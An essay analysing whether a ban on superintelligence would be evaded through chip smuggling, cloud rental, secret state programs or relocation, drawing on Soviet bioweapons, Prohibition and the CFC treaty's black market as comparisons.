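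Trade economists would expect a price gap like this to attract smugglers, because it pays for their losses, as it does for drug dealers. A smuggler who loses a share *s* of shipments has to sell the rest at 1/(1 − *s*) times their cost to break even, before any other expenses. Losing a quarter of the chips therefore requires a markup of 33%, and a smuggler who can double the price could lose half of them and still break even. Making chips scarcer in China raises the price there, so smugglers can risk losing a larger share of their shipments without losing money.

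The events of 2025 fit this account, though not perfectly. Smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of chips into China in roughly the three months after the United States restricted the H20, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Epoch AI cites, and black-market demand appeared to fall when the restriction ended. However, buyers in those months most wanted the B200, a newer and far more powerful chip than the H20, so some of the surge may have happened because a better product had come out.

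The markup on smuggled chips is small compared with the price rises that the Cato Institute reports for alcohol under Prohibition. By Becker and colleagues' reasoning, this suggests that smuggling chips has been cheap and fairly safe. Buyers also had alternatives, such as renting chips abroad, which limited what they would pay for smuggled ones.

Enforcement was short of money. CNAS estimates that smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all US export controls. That budget had shrunk after inflation, even though BIS had taken on the new chip rules and much more sanctions-related work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The White House asked Congress to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026.

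Higher prices can pay for more smuggling, but they can't create another source of advanced chips the way they created new coca fields. Every H100 in China came from the same production line as the H100s in Texas. The trade therefore resembles the diversion of cold medicines to methamphetamine makers more than it resembles moonshining, because smugglers take a product from a large lawful market and make none of it themselves.

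### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle a chip if it can use one over the internet. Exporters have long needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips would be installed, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them in May. But until November 2026, it was generally legal for a company from another country to buy the chips, install them in a country such as Malaysia, and rent them to Chinese customers. Megaspeed did this for Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies.

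Renting chips through the cloud may matter about as much as smuggling them. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and that rental could add over 60% to the computing power China owns. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips rented abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

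American officials were slow to act on Chinese firms renting chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that in August BIS was still working out how the firms did this, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew attention to the practice. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give BIS clear authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it was not yet law in December.

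The November rule avoids that obstacle by restricting the hardware. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

The market reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. A government that controls a chokepoint can evidently disrupt even a legal, multibillion-dollar trade quickly, as Hungary did when it stopped exporting methaqualone.

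Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, warned that if the United States restricted only foreign data centres, Chinese firms would have a reason to rent from American ones instead. Such a shift would be another example of the balloon effect, but the activity would move to the country that wrote the rule, where the authorities could stop it most easily.

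### What would be different under a ban

The black market in chips is the best evidence opponents of a ban have that people will evade controls on AI hardware. Chips are small for their value and easy to resell. Smuggled chips also accumulate because, unlike drugs, they aren't used up by the people who buy them. If governments adopted a ban, the owners of several hundred thousand smuggled chips in China would already have a reason not to declare them.

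Advocates can reply that the United States attempted this with one underfunded agency and very little tracking. In 2025, CNAS recommended that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changed hands, and that chips be able to show they were not in China. A ban could go further and track every new chip from the factory onwards, as in the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe. China also remains far behind despite the smuggling. King estimates that it owns less than 5% as much computing power as the United States.

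Lawful trade makes the present rules especially hard to enforce. Advanced chips are legal in most of the world, so smugglers can buy them openly in one country and only have to hide the last stage of the journey. Selling them is legal even in China, so researchers could find them on ordinary shopping sites. The Chinese government has little reason to help enforce an American rule aimed at its own industry. If China joined a treaty banning these sales, sellers there would have to hide from their own police, which would also make them harder for outsiders to count.

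But a ban would not necessarily fix weak enforcement, which was more than an oversight. The United States loosened its rules in 2025 and 2026 while Nvidia was lobbying to sell more chips to China, much as makers of cold medicines won exemptions from controls on ephedrine. Unless a ban also shrank the lawful market for AI chips, chipmakers would have the same reason to resist close tracking, and the money to do it.

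Even with closer tracking, enforcing the treaty draft's ceiling would require catching quite small purchases. A buyer with 300 H100s, a typical large order on the Chinese black market, would exceed the ceiling in about eleven weeks, although repeating Grok 4's training run on those chips would take about 90 years.

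## Would a ban move development into secret government programs?

Few private buyers of smuggled chips could use them to train a frontier model, but a government has the money, land and secrecy laws to do it. A rich drug cartel might find the money, but it would have to hide a large data centre and a staff of specialists from the local police. A government controls the police, so it has to hide the project only from foreigners. It also has no customers to reach, whereas drug dealers have to be easy for buyers to find, which often lets the police find them too.

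People who design verification systems for AI treaties mostly plan for violations by governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats well-resourced states as the main threat. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who is also first author of the treaty draft, considers companies and academics as well. He expects known AI companies to generally obey the law and rogue academics to make slow progress, if any. Governments can also obstruct a search in ways that private offenders can't. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a government can bar surveillance aircraft from its airspace, and that foreigners can't monitor power use without help from the country's electricity companies.

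### The Soviet biological weapons program

In the best-known case of a government secretly breaking a ban, the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, beginning in the 1970s. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though they may keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

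The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, which was supposedly a civilian biotechnology organisation but mainly developed biological weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed 30,000–40,000 people. It had five major military research institutes, three pilot plants and five production plants that could also make civilian goods. The institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, had at least forty fermentation tanks, each two storeys tall. Biopreparat's scientists engineered bacteria to resist many antibiotics and worked on weapons that would spread diseases such as tularemia and Marburg fever.

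An accident almost exposed the wider Soviet program in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons plant, but the United States had no right to inspect the site. Some Western scientists found the official story plausible for years.

Western governments learned the real size of the Soviet biological weapons program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a program ten times larger than they had suspected. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Also in 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged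 that the program had existed and ordered an end to it.

By then, Biopreparat had kept its main purpose secret for about 15 years, roughly as long as Iran hid its enrichment work. But Iran had not built a bomb when the work was exposed, while the Soviet Union had been making biological weapons all along.

### Did the treaty cause the secrecy?

The Soviet program had always been secret, so the treaty did not drive it underground. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the 1950s it built reserve weapons capacity inside new civilian factories. It kept most military research secret whether or not a treaty covered it.

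The treaty may still have encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its program. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks, so a secret Soviet arsenal would have no American equivalent. Signing the treaty also gave Soviet leaders a stronger reason to disguise the work as civilian.

However, the Soviet Union also had a reason to expand its program that did not depend on the treaty. In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes between organisms, and leading Soviet scientists persuaded the government that the country had fallen behind in the field. Alibekov also said later that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own program. He changed his mind only after touring American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. Regular inspections might have corrected that mistake much earlier and made Biopreparat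 harder to hide.

Treaties with strong verification have a better record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures in the systems that monitored three agreements on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear missiles (the INF Treaty, START and New START), or in the network that detects nuclear tests. It reports at most a few known attempts at serious violations, including the development of a banned missile, and the systems detected all of them. This record omits any violation that nobody discovered. Missiles and nuclear explosions are also easier to detect than germs in a fermentation tank.

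The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. On this view, American companies would obey the rules, and the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own members did not. The institute cites Soviet conduct under nuclear arms treaties, but the biological weapons treaty is a closer match, since the United States disarmed while the Soviet Union expanded its programme. Whatever China would accept in practice, the Soviet case is a good reason to reject an AI treaty that relies on promises, but it is less relevant to a treaty with inspectors in the data centres.

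### What a secret AI program would need

A secret program would need about 100,000 H100 chips and 100 megawatts of power for 100 days just to repeat Grok 4's training, and nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take.

The program would probably have to collect its chips before the ban began or soon afterwards. If governments then tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed.

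The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, has tried to estimate how large that stock could be. In its 2026 scenario, the United States and China make a deal to slow AI development. A commenter on the group's *Plan A* post quotes its estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of later detection.

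That median implies a world total of more than 100 million H100-equivalents, at least five times what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so it applies to a deal made some years from now. The same percentages of the 2025 total would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips, which could repeat Grok 4's training in sixteen months with the smaller number or five weeks with the larger.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the same group thinks governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% amounts to more chips every year as the world's stock grows. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. If so, delaying a ban would make it easier to equip a secret program.

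Research can begin with very few chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret program would need a much bigger cluster to find out which of its ideas were worth using.

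A hidden project would also progress more slowly than an open one. *Plan A* estimates that cutting research computing by a factor of ten would slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a factor of about six (with a range of 3.5 to 8). A hidden project with 170,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what OpenAI was using in December 2025, might therefore take six years to make the progress OpenAI would make in one. If the same rule held for a further tenfold cut, a project with 17,000 would take 36 years. The 36-year figure is only an extrapolation, and the six-year figure depends on how fast AI software is improving now, which the group is unsure about.

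A site with 17,000 H100s would draw about 17 megawatts, not much more than Iraq's enrichment method needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. Sites are harder to detect physically when they are deliberately concealed, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites several times that size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends looking for undeclared clusters through inspections, satellite images and records from data centre equipment suppliers. According to the paper, however, these methods would probably be less effective against a well-hidden site with strict security.

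### Who might expose it

If the building stays hidden, governments have to rely on people for information. Scher reviewed 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research and concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective against secret projects. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more than money to a scientist in an authoritarian country.

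Inspectors could interview researchers and search laboratories too. Scher notes that research often leaves a paper trail, because scientists benefit from writing down their ideas and results. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever done so. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another of cheating and risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. Members of an AI treaty could be just as reluctant to use the same power.

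A secret program that ran short of chips might try to use a declared data centre for its largest training runs. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for those runs, probably with automated tools, and look for unfamiliar methods that could have come from banned research. These reviews could stop a small secret laboratory from applying its discoveries on a large scale. He acknowledges that they would do nothing about a program with enough chips of its own.

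The Soviet case suggests that whistleblowers may take a long time to appear. If Biopreparat had an average of 20,000 employees during the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, there was one defection that exposed the program in 300,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a program with 300 people would have about a 1% chance of exposure over ten years. Each employee would have to be about 70 times as likely to talk for that chance to reach 50%.

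One case can't establish a reliable rate. Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and many Biopreparat employees may not have known what their work was for. Rewards, asylum and regular interviews could make disclosure much more likely. Still, the calculation shows how much easier it is for 300 people to keep a secret than for 30,000.

A secret project would need fewer people if AI could do research. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that companies would need fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly and Maven. Dragonfly was Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and Maven was its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. Both became public in 2018, and employees protested against them.

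*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists leaks as an objection to the idea that a company could hide such an AI project, because the risk of a leak grows with the importance of the work as well as the number of people who know about it. An employee who thinks the project could kill everyone has a far stronger reason to speak out than one who dislikes a search engine. The essay also lists the objection that foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out.

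In June 2026 Scher wrote that human researchers still mattered, but AI might do a substantial share of the research, or all of it, by the time a treaty took effect. If so, a secret program would need chips and a capable model, but few or no expert researchers. He doubts that AI companies' security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing such a model.

A secret program would still need some people to approve the budget, build and guard the site, and repair the machines. They could notice an undeclared data centre without understanding the research. But a treaty that relied mainly on watching a few thousand AI experts would lose much of its value. As Scher points out, governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring AI systems than to closely monitoring people, but they can only monitor systems that run on chips they have found.

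### What the treaty draft proposes

Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects as one way their treaty could fail. They assume that the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips, so their draft doesn't depend on voluntary declarations, and it supports each country's own intelligence gathering as well as joint inspections.

They think large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but governments might build them as they came to see AI's strategic importance. They give this as one reason to act early. It also complicates the claim that a ban would cause secrecy, because governments could start secret programs without a ban, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

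Researchers disagree about how soon verification could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted to check results without revealing secrets. The hardware would only cover data centres that governments had declared. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, but they say most of the methods they considered need years of development. They would concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain rather than count on finding secret data centres.

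More thorough inspections would also create problems. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each extra check could reveal strategically valuable information, while limiting the checks leaves doubts that domestic opponents can exploit. Russia, Britain and the United States had a similar problem after they agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites. The arrangement collapsed within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military laboratories.

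If a government found a secret project, the draft treaty would have it start with diplomacy and sanctions. According to the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the drafters work, the treaty would also allow narrow cyber and military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. This threat might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and would be leading the coalition meant to carry out the attack.

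A treaty could collapse because one side wrongly believed the other had a secret program. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might weigh the risk of a hidden project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Biopreparat's scientists worked for years in the mistaken belief that they had an American rival. Under an AI treaty, each side would need convincing evidence that the other had stopped, which is harder to provide than evidence that nobody has found a violation.

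### Is hidden work more dangerous than open work?

Some opponents of a ban accept that it would reduce AI development but argue that the remaining work would be more dangerous, because fewer people could spot mistakes and nobody could ask outsiders for help. After the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, for example, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which concealed that victims had inhaled the anthrax. However, AI companies already keep some of their work secret. The AI Futures Project guessed that they typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists.

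Suppose a share *s* of AI progress survives a ban, and each unit of this hidden progress is *r* times as dangerous as a unit of open progress. Total danger under the ban is then *s* × *r* times what it would have been without one, so the ban makes things worse only if *s* × *r* is greater than 1.

If 5% of progress survives a ban, hidden work must be more than 20 times as dangerous as open work for the ban to increase total danger. If 65% survives, hidden work must be only about 1.5 times as dangerous. The 5% figure is consistent with Scher's guess that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls this guess speculative, and progress might fall by less than effort if the remaining researchers concentrated on the best ideas. American drinking settled at roughly 65% of its previous level in the later years of Prohibition.

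This formula works for bootleg liquor because each bottle does its own harm and the harms add up. It fails if a single success could be catastrophic, because then what matters is whether and when anyone succeeds. A program that has done 5% of the work needed for superintelligence may have built nothing dangerous, but a program that finishes the work could cause the whole disaster by itself.

Suppose open development would produce superintelligence in five years, a hidden program progresses at a constant fraction *s* of that speed, and other governments have a 10% chance of discovering the program each year. These numbers are invented for illustration. The smaller *s* is, the longer the program takes, and the more likely other governments are to discover it before it produces superintelligence.

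| Share of progress that survives (*s*) | How dangerous hidden work must be for the ban to backfire, by the simple formula | Years until the hidden program succeeds | Chance that it is still hidden by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 20 times | 100 | 0.003% |
| 10% | More than 10 times | 50 | 0.5% |
| 65% | More than 1.5 times | 7.7 | 44% |

In this example, slower progress helps because it delays success and gives other governments more time to find the program. The calculation also assumes all the surviving work is in one place. If the work were split evenly among fifty groups that did not share results, none might ever finish. A single government program is therefore more dangerous than many small ones with the same total resources.

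The value of *r* also has an upper limit, because no probability can exceed 100%. If superintelligence built in the open had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, superintelligence built in secret could be at most five times as dangerous. Suppose the risk in secret was 60%, and someone would certainly build superintelligence without a ban. The ban would then reduce the risk of catastrophe as long as it kept the chance of a secret success below one in three. If, as some people believe, any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, secrecy adds no danger, and a ban is useful to the extent that it delays or prevents success.

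The weakest assumption in the table is that the hidden program's speed stays constant. If the program started at 5% of the open pace but doubled its speed every five years, perhaps because AI was doing more of the research, it would succeed in about 19 years instead of 100. It would have about a one in eight chance of still being hidden by then.

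## Would a ban move development to permissive countries?

Companies barred from building superintelligence would not have to hide if they could move to a country that allowed the work. If only one country had a ban, they could look anywhere else in the world, but a treaty would limit them to countries that refused to join or that joined and didn't enforce it.

### A ban in one country

Supporters of a ban use the relocation argument too. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, sets out the position of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI opposes a halt to building data centres only in the United States, partly because American companies could build in the United Arab Emirates or China instead, or stay at home and spend the money on better algorithms. The paper cites an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language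 model, cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73.

Their evidence that a company would leave is thin. They cite a New Yorker report that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, suggested in the company's early days that it could start a bidding war among world powers, including China and Russia. OpenAI was small then, so his suggestion is weak evidence of what a company with gigawatts of data centres would do.

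Leahy and Alfour nonetheless want individual countries to ban superintelligence itself. This looks inconsistent, because a company forbidden to pursue its main goal has more reason to leave than one that can't build new data centres. They answer that data centres also serve science, business and the armed forces, so a country that stops building them grows weaker while its rivals carry on. Superintelligence, they argue, would be uncontrollable and would threaten whichever country built it, so a country loses nothing by forbidding it. If they are right, a national ban does no harm even if companies relocate, though it would not be enough on its own.

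Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, takes a similar view in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition. Companies could easily leave Britain after a ban. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, but its parent company could move the forbidden work to California.

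An American ban would be harder to escape, though it might not achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate assumes only that Chinese companies continue their work, so they could catch up sooner if American researchers and money moved to China.

### What a developer would need abroad

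A developer who left the United States would need chips, electricity, staff, money and a willing host country. Staff are probably the easiest to move, and some have moved without a ban. Leahy and Alfour point out that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is starting an AI company in France, and that several researchers from leading American laboratories have gone to work in China.

Getting chips abroad would be much harder. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, and they have to obey American law wherever their data centres are. The remaining 29% was more than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some of it also American-owned. A developer could rent or buy some of this capacity, but would need a supply of new chips to keep up. The export rule of November 2026 exempts American buyers, so an American company planning to leave could still send chips to Malaysia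 unless the government closed that exemption before the ban began.

Malaysia and its neighbours have shown they can host large amounts of AI hardware. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, which would have been enough for a training run like Grok 4's. But the business depends on imported chips, and the new rule disrupted it within weeks.

The Gulf states have abundant energy and capital, but they import their chips. A developer also couldn't build there unnoticed. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes how the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But a company working legally in the Emirates would have no need to hide, so other governments would have to cut off its supplies or persuade its host to stop it.

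China is the only likely host that makes its own advanced AI chips on a large scale. But it has far less computing power than the United States, so an American company that moved there would have to compete with Chinese developers for scarce chips.

A relocated developer's revenue would depend on whether it could still sell to the country it had left. Foreign distillers prospered under Prohibition because smugglers carried their whisky to American drinkers. An AI company in Abu Dhabi could serve Americans over the internet, but if the ban also covered foreign services, the company would lose its large business customers there, because they could hardly hide what they were buying.

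A host government would also have to accept the risk of American retaliation. Some might accept it because they expect superintelligence to bring enormous wealth or power. But a country that depends on the United States for its chips and its defence would risk much more than the Bahamas did by letting merchants sell rum.

### Why treaty membership explains so little

A treaty is supposed to leave developers with no permissive country to move to. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. Nearly every country, including the three that grow most of the world's coca, also belongs to the UN drug conventions, the first of which dates from 1961. Nuclear and drug controls have had such different results that treaty membership can't be the main explanation.

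A government without nuclear weapons can keep its central promise under the nuclear treaty by not building a bomb. But under the drug conventions, it has to stop other people from producing and selling drugs, including some in districts it barely controls. Colombia, for example, can have a record coca crop even when its government sincerely wants less coca.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have been less likely than other countries to build nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever joining, and North Korea joined and then left. But governments that wanted a bomb had a reason not to sign, so the treaty can't account for all of its members' restraint.

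An AI treaty would require governments to limit their own AI development and to police that of others. Policing a dozen companies with enormous data centres is much easier than policing coca farmers. But the treaty would also have to deal with private firms, a large lawful market and countries that saw an advantage in staying out. The nuclear treaty offers little guidance on that combination, and the treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a better guide.

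### How the CFC treaty discouraged relocation

CFCs were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required developed countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998. Governments later agreed that developed countries would phase them out completely by the end of 1995, with a few exceptions for essential uses, and gave developing countries until 2010.

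The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol worried that CFC makers would move to countries outside the treaty. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains how they tried to prevent this. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A company that moved to a non-member country therefore couldn't sell these goods to the markets it had left. The treaty also discouraged members from exporting the technology for making CFCs.

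A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions if it obeyed the same limits and supplied data to prove it, according to the text published by the UN Environment Programme. According to the policy researcher Duncan Brack, negotiators later disagreed about whether the restrictions were mainly meant to get countries to join or to stop industry from migrating.

South Korea is the clearest case of a country that joined the Montreal Protocol under pressure. Its CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards. The treaty required members to consider banning imports of goods that non-members had made with CFCs, even if none remained in the product, which threatened South Korea's sales to the United States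 and Europe. South Korea joined in 1992.

Members dropped that threat because their experts advised in 1993 that CFCs used in making electronics were often undetectable and that testing for them would cost far more than it was worth.

Trade restrictions weren't enough to bring India and China into the Montreal Protocol. Both made it clear that they would join only if richer countries helped to pay. Members set up a fund with $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million to cover the two countries' entry. As membership grew, outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with, which gave them more reason to join. By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties. The 24 countries outside it had about 120 million people and no significant CFC industry.

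The OECD found very few documented cases of CFC producers relocating to escape the Montreal Protocol. It could not separate the effect of the trade restrictions from that of the funding. Substitutes also became available sooner and cost less than industry had predicted, so many companies had little reason to move.

### The black market in CFCs

The different deadlines left some members free to make what others had banned. China's CFC production rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history of the illegal trade by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Much of the increase presumably met growing demand in China, but some was smuggled into the United States and Europe.

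The smuggling had causes other than the longer deadline. Most of the illegal CFCs that reached the United States in the mid-1990s came from Russia, which had the same deadline as other developed countries and missed it. China became the main source later in the decade. Taxes also made smuggling profitable before the American ban on new CFCs took effect in 1996. In 1995 the Roanoke Times put the duties and excise taxes at almost $6 a pound.

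American officials informally estimated the illegal imports at about 10,000 tons a year, the newspaper reported, while the campaign group Ozone Action used a figure of 22,000. For Europe, Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* gives estimates of about 8,000 tonnes in 1995 and 6,500 in 1996, calculated by subtracting the legal supply from estimated total sales. Other industry analysts estimated the European trade at 10,000–20,000 tonnes a year.

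Profits on smuggled CFCs were far higher than those on smuggled AI chips, which sell for perhaps twice the manufacturer's price. CFCs that cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico sold for $13–20 on the American black market, according to the Minnesota Daily. Smugglers changed routes when the police caught up with them. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*, a customs official described a shift from Miami to the Mexican border that closely resembled the pattern in drug smuggling.

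Still, the black market replaced only a small part of what the treaty had removed. In 1986 the United States used 364,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons (related fire-fighting chemicals), weighted by the damage they do to ozone. Smuggling of 10,000 tons a year was about 3% of that, and Ozone Action's higher figure was under 6%. Illegal alcohol, by contrast, made up for about half of the initial fall in drinking. New refrigerators and factories could use other chemicals, so the remaining demand came largely from owners of old equipment and shrank as that equipment wore out.

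Enforcement helped too. Between 1998 and mid-2003, American courts convicted 119 people of smuggling these chemicals and imposed 76 years in prison and $40 million in fines. The authorities seized only 900 tonnes in that time, a small fraction of the estimated trade, so enforcement probably worked more by deterring smugglers than by seizing their goods. China agreed to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years early, in return for money from the treaty's fund.

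### Illegal CFC-11 after the worldwide ban

From 2010 the treaty banned CFC production in every member country, apart from a few exempt uses, and no important country remained outside it. Soon afterwards, somebody began making large quantities of CFC-11, which manufacturers use to make insulating foam.

Scientists noticed because CFC-11 escapes into the air, where two monitoring networks measure it at remote sites around the world. With production over, its concentration should have fallen faster each year, as old foam and cooling equipment held less of the gas. Instead, the decline slowed from about 2013. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which pointed to a source in the north. Scientists announced the discovery in May 2018.

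Soon afterwards, Environmental Investigation Agency staff interviewed 21 Chinese foam companies, and 18 admitted using CFC-11. In 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* located the emissions by combining measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of how air travelled to the two stations. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise was at least 40–60% of the global increase.

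China inspected factories across the country, and emissions fell sharply. NOAA (2021), the American government's atmospheric research agency, summarised the results of two studies:

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | Emissions from eastern China, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
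| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The global figures come from *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* by Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), who attribute the fall mainly to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) say only that action by Chinese industry and government may have been responsible. Their measurements suggest that production in the region was already declining in 2017–18.

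Illegal production was probably much larger than the rise in emissions, because most of the gas stays inside the foam for years. Montzka and colleagues estimate that illegal production averaged 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Legal production of CFC-11 in all developing countries had peaked at less than 50,000 tonnes a year. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of production. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the global increase, because the monitoring stations don't cover every region well.

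So an industry in a country that belonged to the treaty may have secretly made as much of a banned chemical as the whole developing world once made legally. The rest of the world took about five years to find out, and emissions then returned to their earlier level within two years. A government that wanted to comply with an AI treaty might respond similarly, but other countries would not have the same warning, because training a forbidden model in a data centre leaves no trace like the CFC-11 from a leaking factory, which can be detected in the air thousands of kilometres away.

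### Putting pressure on countries outside an AI agreement

Scher and colleagues propose stricter trade limits than the Montreal Protocol's. Under their draft, only members could own or operate AI chips that might produce superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members would stop exporting those chips, and the equipment to make them, to non-members. If that failed, members could use the same measures they would use against a secret project, from sanctions to direct disruption. They could also reward countries for joining, with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

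Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, but its disputed status would complicate joining a treaty led by China. It has the same problem with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it accepts inspections under a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft suggests a similar agreement for AI.

Miotti, who founded ControlAI, likewise recommends export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tries to build superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour would restrict exports to countries that built data centres above a certain size, and impose sanctions or tariffs on those that automated too much of their economies.

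Chips give members more leverage over outsiders than CFCs did, because the AI chip industry is far harder to reproduce than CFC production. But chips aren't used up the way a refrigerator repairer's cylinder of CFCs is, so a country cut off from new chips can keep using its old ones for years. It could also sell products made with its AI to members. Members could block a foreign chatbot, but they would struggle to identify a drug or a piece of software that a forbidden model had helped to design, just as they could not identify circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

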